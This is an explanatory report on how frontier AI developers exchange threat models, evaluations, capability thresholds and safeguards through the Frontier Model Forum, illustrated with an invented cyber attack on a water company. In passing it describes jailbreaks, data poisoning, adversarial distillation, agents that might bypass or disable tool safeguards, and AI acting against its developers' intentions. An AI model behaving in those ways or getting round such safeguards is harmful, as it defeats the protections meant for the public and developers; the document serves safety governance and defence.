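# How frontier AI companies share threat models, evaluations and safety practices

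## What threat-model sharing is and how it began

Threat-model sharing is the practice of AI companies telling one another how their systems could help cause large-scale harm, and what they have learned about testing for that harm and preventing it. It concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Six developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had a formal agreement to exchange some of this knowledge since March 2025. They take part voluntarily, through an industry-supported non-profit called the Frontier Model Forum (FMF).

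### What a company has to share

Four things are worth sharing, and each is of little use without the others. A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would make a difference. An evaluation tests whether a model has the abilities the threat model describes. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse of a model, or unintended action by it, less likely or less harmful.

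A criminal with little technical training might want to lock the computers of a small water company and demand money. He has to learn what software the company runs, find a weakness in it that nobody has fixed, write code that exploits the weakness, spread from the first machine to the rest of the network, and encrypt the files. A search engine will get him through the first step, and he can buy the encrypting program ready-made, but the steps in between take skill he lacks. A threat model of this attack describes the criminal, the target and the steps, and includes the claim that an AI model could do the middle steps for him or teach him how. This help is usually called uplift, which means how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the tools he would otherwise have.

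The AI company can use that claim to decide what to test. Its staff could build a sealed copy of such a network, put the model inside and count how often it gets from the first machine to the backups. Suppose it succeeds in three runs out of ten. To judge that result, the company needs to have decided before the test what success rate is too high. In this example, it has already written down that it will not release a model able to carry a novice through these steps without extra protection. The company then adds safeguards at the steps where the criminal was stuck. It might train the model to refuse requests for working attack code, and watch accounts for a series of requests that resembles the attack. Blocking questions about what software water companies use would annoy honest customers and stop no attackers, because they could still find the answers with a search engine. The Frontier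 Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives much the same advice, which is to find the steps that hold attackers back now and focus the safety effort there.

The thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in February 2026 differ between companies. Amazon's covered a model that helps a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their use. One of Meta's required a break-in, automated from start to finish, at a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection. The water company's attacker is a novice exploiting an old weakness in a badly defended network, so on its face the case would meet neither threshold. Google DeepMind's depended on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale", and a thousand such attacks might well qualify. Two companies could therefore get the same three out of ten on the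 same test and respond differently. The Forum concedes that terms such as "significant" uplift leave room for judgement and make companies hard to compare. It also leaves open how to weigh a small gain for very many novices against a large gain for one attacker.

A threshold of this kind is also only half of the decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of its members' practice, distinguishes an "enabling capability threshold", past which a model without extra safeguards could make extreme harm possible, from an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", which the company applies once those safeguards are in place. The water-company test belongs to the enabling capability threshold. To clear the deployment threshold, the company would have to show that its refusals and monitoring hold when someone tries to get round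 them. A company that shares only its test scores therefore leaves out what another company would need to judge whether the release was safe.

Some researchers have tried to quantify how AI test scores relate to real-world harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains nine models of cyber attacks. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes four quantities: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage follows. The inputs include scores on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). If total damage is the product of the four quantities, an AI model that raises each by half raises the damage about fivefold. But the inputs rest in part on experts' estimates, so the results are less certain than their precision suggests. The Frontier Model Forum says that numerical estimates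 of frontier AI risk often come from consulting experts, whereas nuclear engineers can work from records of how often components failed.

The companies do this only for a narrow class of risk. The harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to it, it could arrive quickly or be impossible to undo, and the AI model must add something that existing tools do not offer. The companies cover these risks in published documents that the FMF calls frontier AI frameworks, which set out thresholds and what happens when a model reaches them. Each of the members' frameworks covers at least two of three fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber attacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. In a threat model for that last field, there may be no criminal, and the companies have to explain how the AI system itself could act against its developers'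 intentions. The FMF acknowledges that they have no historical precedent to draw on.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) uses four criteria to distinguish three activities that policy debates had often blurred together.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
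|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing; no event has to set it off | After a defined kind of event, within a set period | At once, while the incident is under way |
| Direction | Between all the participants | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | To learn together and prevent harm | To give authorities awareness and oversight | To contain the damage and recover |
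| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

If the AI company notices someone using its model to plan the attack on the water company and closes the account before anything happens, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Under the FMF's scheme, the company would describe the method to other developers through a sharing channel. If the attack succeeds and the law makes such an event reportable, the company must notify the authority the law names. Meanwhile, its engineers and lawyers, perhaps with outside investigators, work to cut off the attacker and find out what went wrong. Sharing is usually voluntary and reporting is usually compulsory, though a company can also choose to brief a government.

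The FMF argues for keeping sharing separate from reporting because companies will say less in a sharing forum if their remarks can trigger a legal duty to report. It adds that a very broad duty would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. Both points are reasonable, but they also suit the FMF's members, who would have to do the reporting. Keeping the two separate also has a drawback for the public, because when near misses go only into a voluntary channel, the companies decide which early warnings a government sees. A separate channel for near misses could include governments, and the FMF lists them as possible participants in information sharing, but its own agreement began with only companies.

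### From a White House promise to a signed agreement

AI companies promised to share safety information before they had a forum for doing so. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the second of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The wording is soft, but each company also made one concrete promise, to establish or join a forum for sharing this information.

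Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, listed three areas of work: identifying best practices, advancing safety research, and setting up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information among companies, governments and others. Confino (2023), reporting on the launch for Fortune, quoted a commentator named Fagan, who thought policymakers were responsible for ensuring that the industry's input did not lead to lax rules written almost entirely by the industry.

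In late 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Around the same time, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a primer on such frameworks. The two companies' frameworks included thresholds, which gave the rivals something definite to compare.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 20 May 2024. Like every member, they had to show that they were developing or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safety measures. The next day, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. On thresholds, the text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety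 Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), went well beyond the White House document. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

The Seoul text was less detailed on sharing. It repeated the promise to work toward information sharing and added that companies should give "trusted actors", including their home governments, the details that they could not publish. The signatories did not specify who else counts as trusted or what they should receive. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses both questions. All six FMF members signed at Seoul, so ten of the original sixteen signatories did not belong to the only industry body with a mandate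 to build a sharing channel. According to the UK government's page on the commitments (2024), more organisations had signed by February 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took twenty months from its founding to set up the channel. It spent the last year of that time working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope of the exchange and its legal protections, and meanwhile tried smaller steps. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on how attackers were using its models, the FMF made sure researchers at the other companies heard about them. In March 2025, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

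Those categories do not name threat models, though a useful warning about a dangerous capability would be hard to write without one. The companies also work on threat models outside the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* exists to develop a shared understanding of threat models, evaluations and safeguards in that field, and the Forum's *Publications* list contains eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026. So the companies do a good deal of their threat-model sharing publicly and in general terms, and use the private channel for details that would be dangerous or commercially awkward to publish.

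Outsiders can't easily tell how much members share through the private channel. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found it "unclear" how the agreement was being implemented and used. Three months later the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It gave no figures or specific examples.

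### Why rivals would tell each other anything

A company that closes a criminal's account cannot stop him from opening another with a competitor, and unless it shares what it saw, the competitor has to detect him without that information. Meserole (2026), the FMF's executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of cyber attacks, drawing on reports from Google and Anthropic. He also described malicious software that called general-purpose models to write harmful functions while it was running. None of his examples follows a group from one company's model to another's, so the argument for sharing rests more on what an attacker could easily do than on a documented case.

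Developers build their models by broadly similar methods, so a jailbreak that works on one model will often work on another, perhaps with small changes. It therefore makes sense for the FMF to alert other companies to jailbreaks of Anthropic's models, so that they can test their own models before the jailbreaks spread.

Each company also sees only its own users. The attacker targeting the water company might ask one company's model for the attack code and another's for help moving through the network. Each request could look like a student's exercise or a security engineer's work. Only someone who saw both requests would recognise the plan, and neither company would see both unless they shared what they had seen.

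A less obvious reason for sharing comes from how some companies set risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reports that some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available. To do this, a company has to know what its competitors' models can do. It also has to make the comparison carefully, because if every company measures itself against the last release, the accepted level of danger can rise gradually without anyone having chosen it. The FMF calls this "risk creep", and knowing more about one another's models does not by itself prevent it.

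An agreement among six companies cannot prevent some of the danger. Meserole warned the subcommittee about adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission to copy its abilities. The copy gains those abilities but not the original's safeguards. Members can warn each other when someone tries to copy a model, but once a copy has been released openly, the original developer's refusals and monitoring no longer protect anyone from it.

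But companies also have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. What they share may help a competitor, draw a regulator's attention or turn up in a lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear these outcomes.

The early documents left room for regulation to follow voluntary sharing. The White House called the 2023 commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep to them until regulation on the same issues came into force. When the Seoul commitments came out, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in remarks carried by Tech Monitor, but said that regulatory measures would have to accompany them. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a new standards body without government oversight,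 which they hope to launch by early 2027. The plan makes it pressing to ask what companies achieve by sharing threat models, evaluations and safety practices, and how far such sharing can replace binding rules.

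## Writing a threat model that another company can use

A threat model that serves one company well can be of little use to another, because a competitor's safety team has only the document and may not know what its writers meant by "a novice" or "a serious attack". That team needs to know who the attacker is, what resources he has, what harm he could do, and what steps lead there. It also needs to know which step stops most attackers today, what an AI model would have to do to get them past it, and what evidence would change the estimate.

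### The parts, and what goes wrong without them

A threat model starts with the attacker because uplift is measured against what a particular person could do without the AI. Help with moving from one machine to the next might triple a beginner's chance of getting through the water company's network and add nothing to a professional's. In its February 2026 cyber report, the Frontier Model Forum asks developers to write down the skills, tools and resources an attack requires, and to cover attackers from novices to "advanced persistent threats", skilled and well-funded groups that often work for a state. If a threat model leaves the attacker out, another company cannot tell whom to recruit for a trial or what to compare them with. The Forum also found that its members' thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers. A company that borrows its competitors' threat models is therefore likely to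 give too little attention to state-backed groups, which may gain less from AI but could do great damage with it.

The Forum suggests starting from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and working back from them with the help of past cases and outside experts. A threat model also needs to state how large the harm would be, because otherwise two companies can agree that a risk is "severe" and mean very different things. OpenAI itself uses two definitions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles the gravest risks, reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.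 Each definition suits its purpose, but the dollar amounts differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The next part of the threat model describes the steps between the attacker and the harm. Without them, the threat model is only a claim like "AI could help criminals attack water companies", which nobody can test. Cyber security already has shared vocabularies for these steps, and the Forum recommends using them. One is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts what attackers do into fourteen "tactics", from gathering information about the target to doing the damage. A company that writes "lateral movement" can expect a competitor to understand that the attacker is spreading from one machine to others.

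A list of steps alone can still mislead, because attackers often have more than one way to complete a step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* therefore records whether the attacker needs all the methods within a step, can try each in turn, or has to pick one. Suppose an attacker can get in with a stolen password (a 0.3 chance) or, independently, through an unpatched server (a 0.2 chance). If the attacker can try both, the chance of getting in is 0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2), or 0.44. A company that knew only about the stolen password could block that route completely and still leave the attacker a 0.2 chance of getting in through the server.

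Some steps hold attackers back far more than others, and a company that doesn't know which ones will be tempted to test whatever is easiest to test. For cyber attacks, the Forum lists five candidates:

- planning the attack;
- finding and exploiting a flaw that the software's maker does not know about (a "zero-day");
- writing complex malicious software;
- gaining wider access inside a network;
- attacking a well-defended target without human help.

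It advises developers to ask whether a model does these things significantly better than the other resources an attacker could use. The answer can change in a few months as defenders fix old flaws and attackers find new ones, so the threat model needs a date.

The description of the model's ability has to be specific enough to turn into a test. "Good at hacking" is too vague, but "can get from an ordinary user's account to an administrator's on an up-to-date office network, without hints" is specific enough. The Forum suggests linking each threat to a particular evaluation, but the link in its own example is loose. It mentions SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix reported faults in ordinary software. That is a useful sign of general programming skill, but it doesn't closely match any step in an attack.

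Last, the threat model should state what evidence would change the company's estimate. The company might write that it will lower its estimate if beginners using the model do no better at the hard step than beginners using a search engine, and raise it if investigators catch a real attacker using a model for that step. A competitor can then tell which of its own findings are worth sending back. Without this information, competitors are likely to send little back and the threat model is likely to become outdated.

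A threat model should also state the standard of proof for deciding that a model has reached a capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model met the threshold. Either conclusion can lead to stricter safeguards, since OpenAI explains in its governance framework that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not show otherwise. A competitor who hears only that a model "reached" a threshold doesn't know whether OpenAI found the capability or failed to rule it out.

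### AI agents and biological tools

The cyber report is based on an attack whose steps people have observed many times. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) covers a case where much less is established. Biological tools are specialised AI systems that help scientists analyse or design biological material. Operating them has usually required expertise, but an AI agent (a model that can plan, use software and carry out long tasks by itself) may be able to operate them for someone without it.

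The Forum distinguishes two dangers. Agents may lower the barriers to existing abilities by helping a person choose a tool, run it and interpret the results. They may also raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts do things that nobody could do before. The two need separate threat models because a beginner lacks expertise that others have, while an expert has reached the limit of current science. The Forum points out that an agent can lower barriers without advancing biology. A company that tested only for scientific discovery would therefore miss this danger.

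A third possibility in the brief is that an AI system does more of the work with little human involvement, which could make harmful activity harder to notice or interrupt.

Testing the agent and the tool separately can miss dangers that arise only when they work together. The Forum therefore wants evaluations of the combination, including whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool's abilities from published research. It doubts that safeguards inside the tools will be enough, because an agent might ignore, bypass or disable them. Safeguards are also needed in the model, in the software that runs the agent, and in checks outside AI, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Monitoring has to change too, because warning signs may be spread over many small actions by the agent, none of which looks suspicious in a single exchange with a user.

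The brief is incomplete as a threat model. It covers the actors and the abilities well, but it does not estimate the size of the harm or identify the obstacle that stops most people who try. Leaving out the obstacle may be wise in a public document, since it would interest people who want to cause harm, and companies may have to share it only through a more restricted channel. The cyber report is closer to a template that another company could fill in.

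### The same words for different threats

Companies condense their threat models into thresholds, often a sentence or two long, that omit most of what a reader needs to apply them.

The table below paraphrases five thresholds. The cyber wording for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, comes from the Forum's January 2026 survey. Anthropic's wording was then in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version it has since replaced. Anthropic's biological threshold, CB-1, comes from *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy. The latest version of the policy that Anthropic (2026) lists is 3.3, in force since 26 May. Version 3.3 revised the separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely.

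| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, "High" | Not specified | Removes obstacles to attacking at scale, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
| Anthropic, cyber (2025 wording) | Not specified | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
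| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining known weapons of potentially catastrophic effect, and deploying them |

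A model might make a skilled team of attackers twice as productive but be unable to run an attack alone. Under the 2025 wording, Anthropic could easily have counted this as enhancing attacks. Google DeepMind would have to estimate the added harm, and OpenAI would have to decide whether the model removes an obstacle to attacking at scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, calls OpenAI's threshold vague and warns that AI could help human attackers enormously before it automates their work. The threshold could cover such help, since its wording is "including by automating", but a competitor can't know whether OpenAI reads it that way. In its governance framework, OpenAI uses much the same wording for its middle tier of cyber risk but specifies that the uplift goes to "small organizations", so the company has in mind an attacker that its better-known threshold doesn't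 mention.

Labels cause more trouble than definitions because people repeat them more widely. Microsoft and OpenAI both call their top level of cyber risk "Critical". According to the Forum's survey, a model can reach Microsoft's level by giving a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities. A model reaches OpenAI's level if, with suitable tools, it can develop working zero-day attacks on many well-defended, critical systems with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. A Microsoft employee who heard that Astra was "Critical" and applied his own company's definition could picture a much weaker model. Labelling a model "Critical" also commits OpenAI to halting its further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

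OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds differ more than they appear to. OpenAI's covers a novice creating the threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it, so a trial that ended in the laboratory could be enough to decide whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. The word "basic" is also ambiguous. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background, while Amazon, in its cyber threshold, describes someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of attacks as "moderately skilled".

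OpenAI also measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021. Suppose that 10% of participants in a trial succeed with 2021 tools, 25% with last year's public AI models and 30% with the new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with 2021 tools, but raises it by a fifth compared with last year's models. A company that received only one of these comparisons could draw the wrong conclusion about its own model.

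The evidence may also fit the threshold only loosely. *CB Threat Models* says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has probably crossed CB-1, partly because its information can save even experts substantial time. But CB-1 concerns people with basic training, and experts' time savings are only indirect evidence of how much the model helps them, since an expert can spot a bad answer that would mislead a beginner.

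Definitions also change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The label "High" may not mean the same thing in the next version as in the 2025 version, so companies that exchange results should attach the threat model and its version.

### Two companies and one attack

The figures in this example are invented. Attackers attempt 1,000 attacks a year like the one on the water company, and each attempt has four steps: getting in, taking full control of the first machine, spreading through the network and locking the files. Among the attempts that reach each step, the success rates are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives an overall success rate of 0.005, or five successful attacks a year.

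Company A believes its model would raise the success rate for spreading through the network from 0.1 to 0.3. Company B believes its model would raise the success rate for taking control of the first machine from 0.2 to 0.4.

| | Getting in | Taking control | Spreading | Locking files | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Company A's estimate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 |
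| Company B's estimate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Both kinds of help | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30 |

The companies would build different tests. Company A would start its model on a machine it already controls and count how often it reaches other machines. Company B would give its model an ordinary user's account and count how often it gains full control. If A's model scored 30% and B's 40%, nobody could say which was more dangerous, because the scores measure different steps.

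Their safeguards would differ in the same way. A would train its model to refuse requests for help with spreading through a network, and would watch for accounts that make them. B would do the same for requests about taking control of a machine. Suppose both models can give both kinds of help. If A's safeguards worked perfectly, A would expect attacks to fall back to five a year, but there would be ten because its model would still help with taking control. If B's safeguards worked perfectly, there would be fifteen because its model would still help with spreading.

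By exchanging threat models, each company learns about a test it has not run. A can test how much its model helps with taking control of a machine, and B can test how much its own helps with spreading. They also learn that an attacker who gets both kinds of help, from one model or two, succeeds 30 times a year, which is more than either company feared. Gains at successive steps multiply, so the total is higher than the 20 they would get by adding A's ten extra attacks and B's five to the original five.

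The two companies may also disagree about how often attackers succeed without AI. Company B might have evidence that attackers using tools they can buy already succeed at the spreading step three times in ten. In that case, there would already be fifteen attacks a year without AI, and the help that worried A would add none. The companies can also misunderstand each other if they define a rate differently. Only ten of the 1,000 attempts get past the spreading step, so someone who divided by all the attempts would report a rate of 0.01 where A reports 0.1.

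The example also shows why the hardest steps deserve attention, since AI has more room to raise a success rate that is low now. A model that made getting in certain would only double the number of successes, from five to ten, while one that made spreading certain would multiply it by ten, to fifty.

### Where real figures come from

Researchers have begun to build models like this with real attacks. In an early study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven experts considered security puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, they estimated how much an AI model that could solve it would improve a criminal group's chance of developing and deploying malware. They put the uplift from the AI models of the time at 5–10%. A company that shares such a figure should say whether it means percentage points or a proportion. If the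 group's chance starts at 20%, an uplift of 10% could raise it to 30% or only to 22%.

The nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* are more detailed. The researchers, led by the non-profit SaferAI, first estimated how much damage each kind of attack does without AI. They drew on data from government agencies, law enforcement, security firms and the press, and a specialist checked each estimate. To find out what AI would add, they asked nine cybersecurity experts about one of the attacks, ransomware against small businesses. For each quantity and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their differences online, then estimated again.

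This took so much of the experts' time that the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight attacks. They prompted it to answer as five different specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible damage for each attack.

The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage for seven of the nine attacks. For the other two, espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware against large companies, expected damage was lower with AI than without it. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current tools would hinder the attackers. But part of the drop comes from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more even ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.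 For the ransomware attack that both human and simulated experts assessed, the human experts' estimates implied far larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same holds for the other attacks, eight of the nine results are too low.

Figures like these can give false precision. If each of four success rates could be out by a factor of two in the same direction, the total could be out by a factor of sixteen, and printing it to one decimal place would hide that. Data are scarce because attackers do not publish their failures and many victims do not disclose attacks. The human experts had trouble too. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently after overlooking that figure. The Frontier Model Forum also considers thresholds based on estimated risk hard to apply reliably, and finds that companies mostly use capability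 thresholds for cyber risk. The researchers accept much of this criticism, and advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now.

They reply that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree, which general descriptions do not. The two companies above could both have written that AI "significantly helps" with the attack and never discovered that they were guarding different steps. This is a good argument for exchanging figures between companies, because another company can correct a wrong one. It is weaker when a company has to decide whether to release a model, because an error may be discovered only after an attack.

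A company can also safely borrow a figure only if it knows what the figure assumes. The nine models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. Company A's figure of fifteen attacks depends on the first assumption. If its safeguards kept the model's help from four attackers in five, the extra ten attacks would fall to two, and the total would be seven. Another company with weaker safeguards would need a different number. The most useful thing to exchange is therefore the list of steps, with a range for each step, the source of each range and what it assumes. The other company can then replace one entry with its own evidence and see how much the total changes.

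## Choosing what to share and running the channel

A list of attack steps that helps a competitor test its model could also show an attacker which obstacle to work on. So for each piece of information, a company has to decide whether to publish it, share it with other developers, share it with a government, or keep it private.

### Deciding who gets an item

The company should consider information hazards first, because it cannot take back what it has published. An information hazard is the risk that true information will spread to people who could use it to do harm. In the water-company example, a general account of how attackers move through networks adds little to what textbooks contain, while working code that exploits an unfixed flaw could do damage the same day. A report without instructions can still pose a subtler risk, called an attention hazard, by giving people the idea of trying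 something.

The usefulness of shared information depends on what the recipient can do with it. A competitor can try a jailbreak on its own model and fix the weakness. A government usually can't fix a model, but it can warn every water company in the country, pursue the attacker and compare the AI company's report with secret intelligence. The public can do none of this, though outside researchers can check whether the company's claims about its model are accurate.

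How much to prepare an item before sharing it depends on how urgent it is. If criminals are already using a jailbreak, a rough description today is more useful to other developers than a careful one next month. A study of how beginners learn from a model is less urgent and can wait for review.

Commercially sensitive information includes training methods and customers' names. A company can often edit these out, because a competitor needs the text of a jailbreak but not the name of the customer who typed it. Outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld an item because it was hazardous or because it was commercially sensitive. The company should record its reason each time, so that someone can later check whether it used safety as an excuse.

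By these standards, the company could publish that its model reached the backups in three out of ten runs. It would send the jailbreak to other developers, tell a government if a foreign state seemed to be behind the attack, and keep the model's training data private.

### Reporting tiers for biology

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets a default for how widely to share each kind of information. The Forum based the tiers on discussions among experts, and it advises companies to share something more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create a hazard.

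| Tier | Who receives it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, field of biology, outline of methods, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, including government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and techniques used to strengthen the model for the test |
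| 3 | Those responsible for reducing the risk, such as the developer or a national security agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

Test results can change an item's tier. A company would normally name the model it tested, unless the test revealed a serious weakness that it hadn't yet fixed. It would publish a sample question but remove the name of the virus. Even within trusted networks, the FMF wants full threat models to stay "mostly private" if the possible harm is very great, so companies would share the least about the threats that are most important for them to understand.

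The experts disagreed about how much to publish about the tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's abilities. Many favoured full publication, which would help other researchers reproduce a score. The FMF put these details in Tier 2 and suggested that companies might publish more general information, such as how many hours the testers spent.

Some experts also wanted companies to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need evidence to check such a claim, and the evidence is less likely to help an attacker. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company may publish little beyond an overall risk level. This is a reasonable way to limit hazards, but it leaves the public with less evidence about the more dangerous models. Competitors and governments then have to check the company's assessment because the public cannot.

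The FMF published the tiers on 18 March 2025 and announced its information-sharing agreement ten days later. The two are hard to reconcile. Tier 3 covers information that companies should keep even from trusted networks, including specific vulnerabilities, yet the agreement exists partly so that developers can tell one another about vulnerabilities. They may be compatible because Tier 3 allows sharing with anyone who needs the information to make a decision, and a developer whose model may have the same flaw arguably does. The tiers also apply only to biology, though a company with a biological jailbreak would still have to decide which document to follow.

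### What the agreement allows

Only the FMF's six members are parties to the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that they can exchange:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from.
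- **Threats** are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member could share who the attackers are, how they get in, or technical traces they leave behind.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks, or acting autonomously.

The definition of threats covers only threats to AI models. If the water company's attacker splits his plan into innocent-looking requests, he does not need to break into a model or trick one. A member might be able to share his pattern of requests under a broad reading of "manipulate", or as evidence of a capability of concern, but the published definitions are unclear on this.

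The agreement also limits recipients to using the information for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "covered uses."

| Covered use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of attackers and build profiles of them |
| Safe development of models | Change how it builds models for safety reasons, for example by creating training examples to close a known gap |
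| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
| Model evaluations | Improve safety and security tests |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Support responsible development and independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
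| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

The uses overlap, and none of them lets a company use a rival's warning to build a more attractive product. This limit is hard to enforce. An engineer who learns that a competitor's model can take over a network may work differently, knowing it is possible. Training examples written to close a safety gap might also make the model more capable. The FMF's public description does not explain who checks for improper use or what happens to a member that breaks the rule.

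The FMF says a narrow scope lets members send the teams who build defences instead of general representatives, makes the information more likely to be useful to those teams, and makes companies more likely to keep taking part. It also wants to avoid duplicating channels for more ordinary AI problems. These are good reasons for the first year of sharing among rivals, though a narrow scope also means members don't have to disclose much else.

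### Following one jailbreak

The FMF has not published an account of any specific item shared through the channel. The steps below show how a hypothetical jailbreak would pass from Company A to Company B, and note which details the FMF has documented and which can only be inferred.

1. **A finds a jailbreak** that makes its model write code for spreading through a network. *Documented in general:* members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks.
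2. **A decides that it may share the item.** *Partly documented:* jailbreaks are in the agreement, but who at a company makes the decision is not public.
3. **A prepares it** by removing customers' details and adding the date, the model version and how often the jailbreak works. *Inferred.*
4. **A sends it through the FMF.** *Documented in general:* the FMF has legal and technical systems for confidential exchange. It has not described whether its staff read each item or whether all the members receive it.
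5. **B's safeguards team receives it.** *Partly documented:* the FMF reports bringing together the teams that work on solutions.
6. **B tries the jailbreak on its own model.** *Inferred,* though the agreement permits it.
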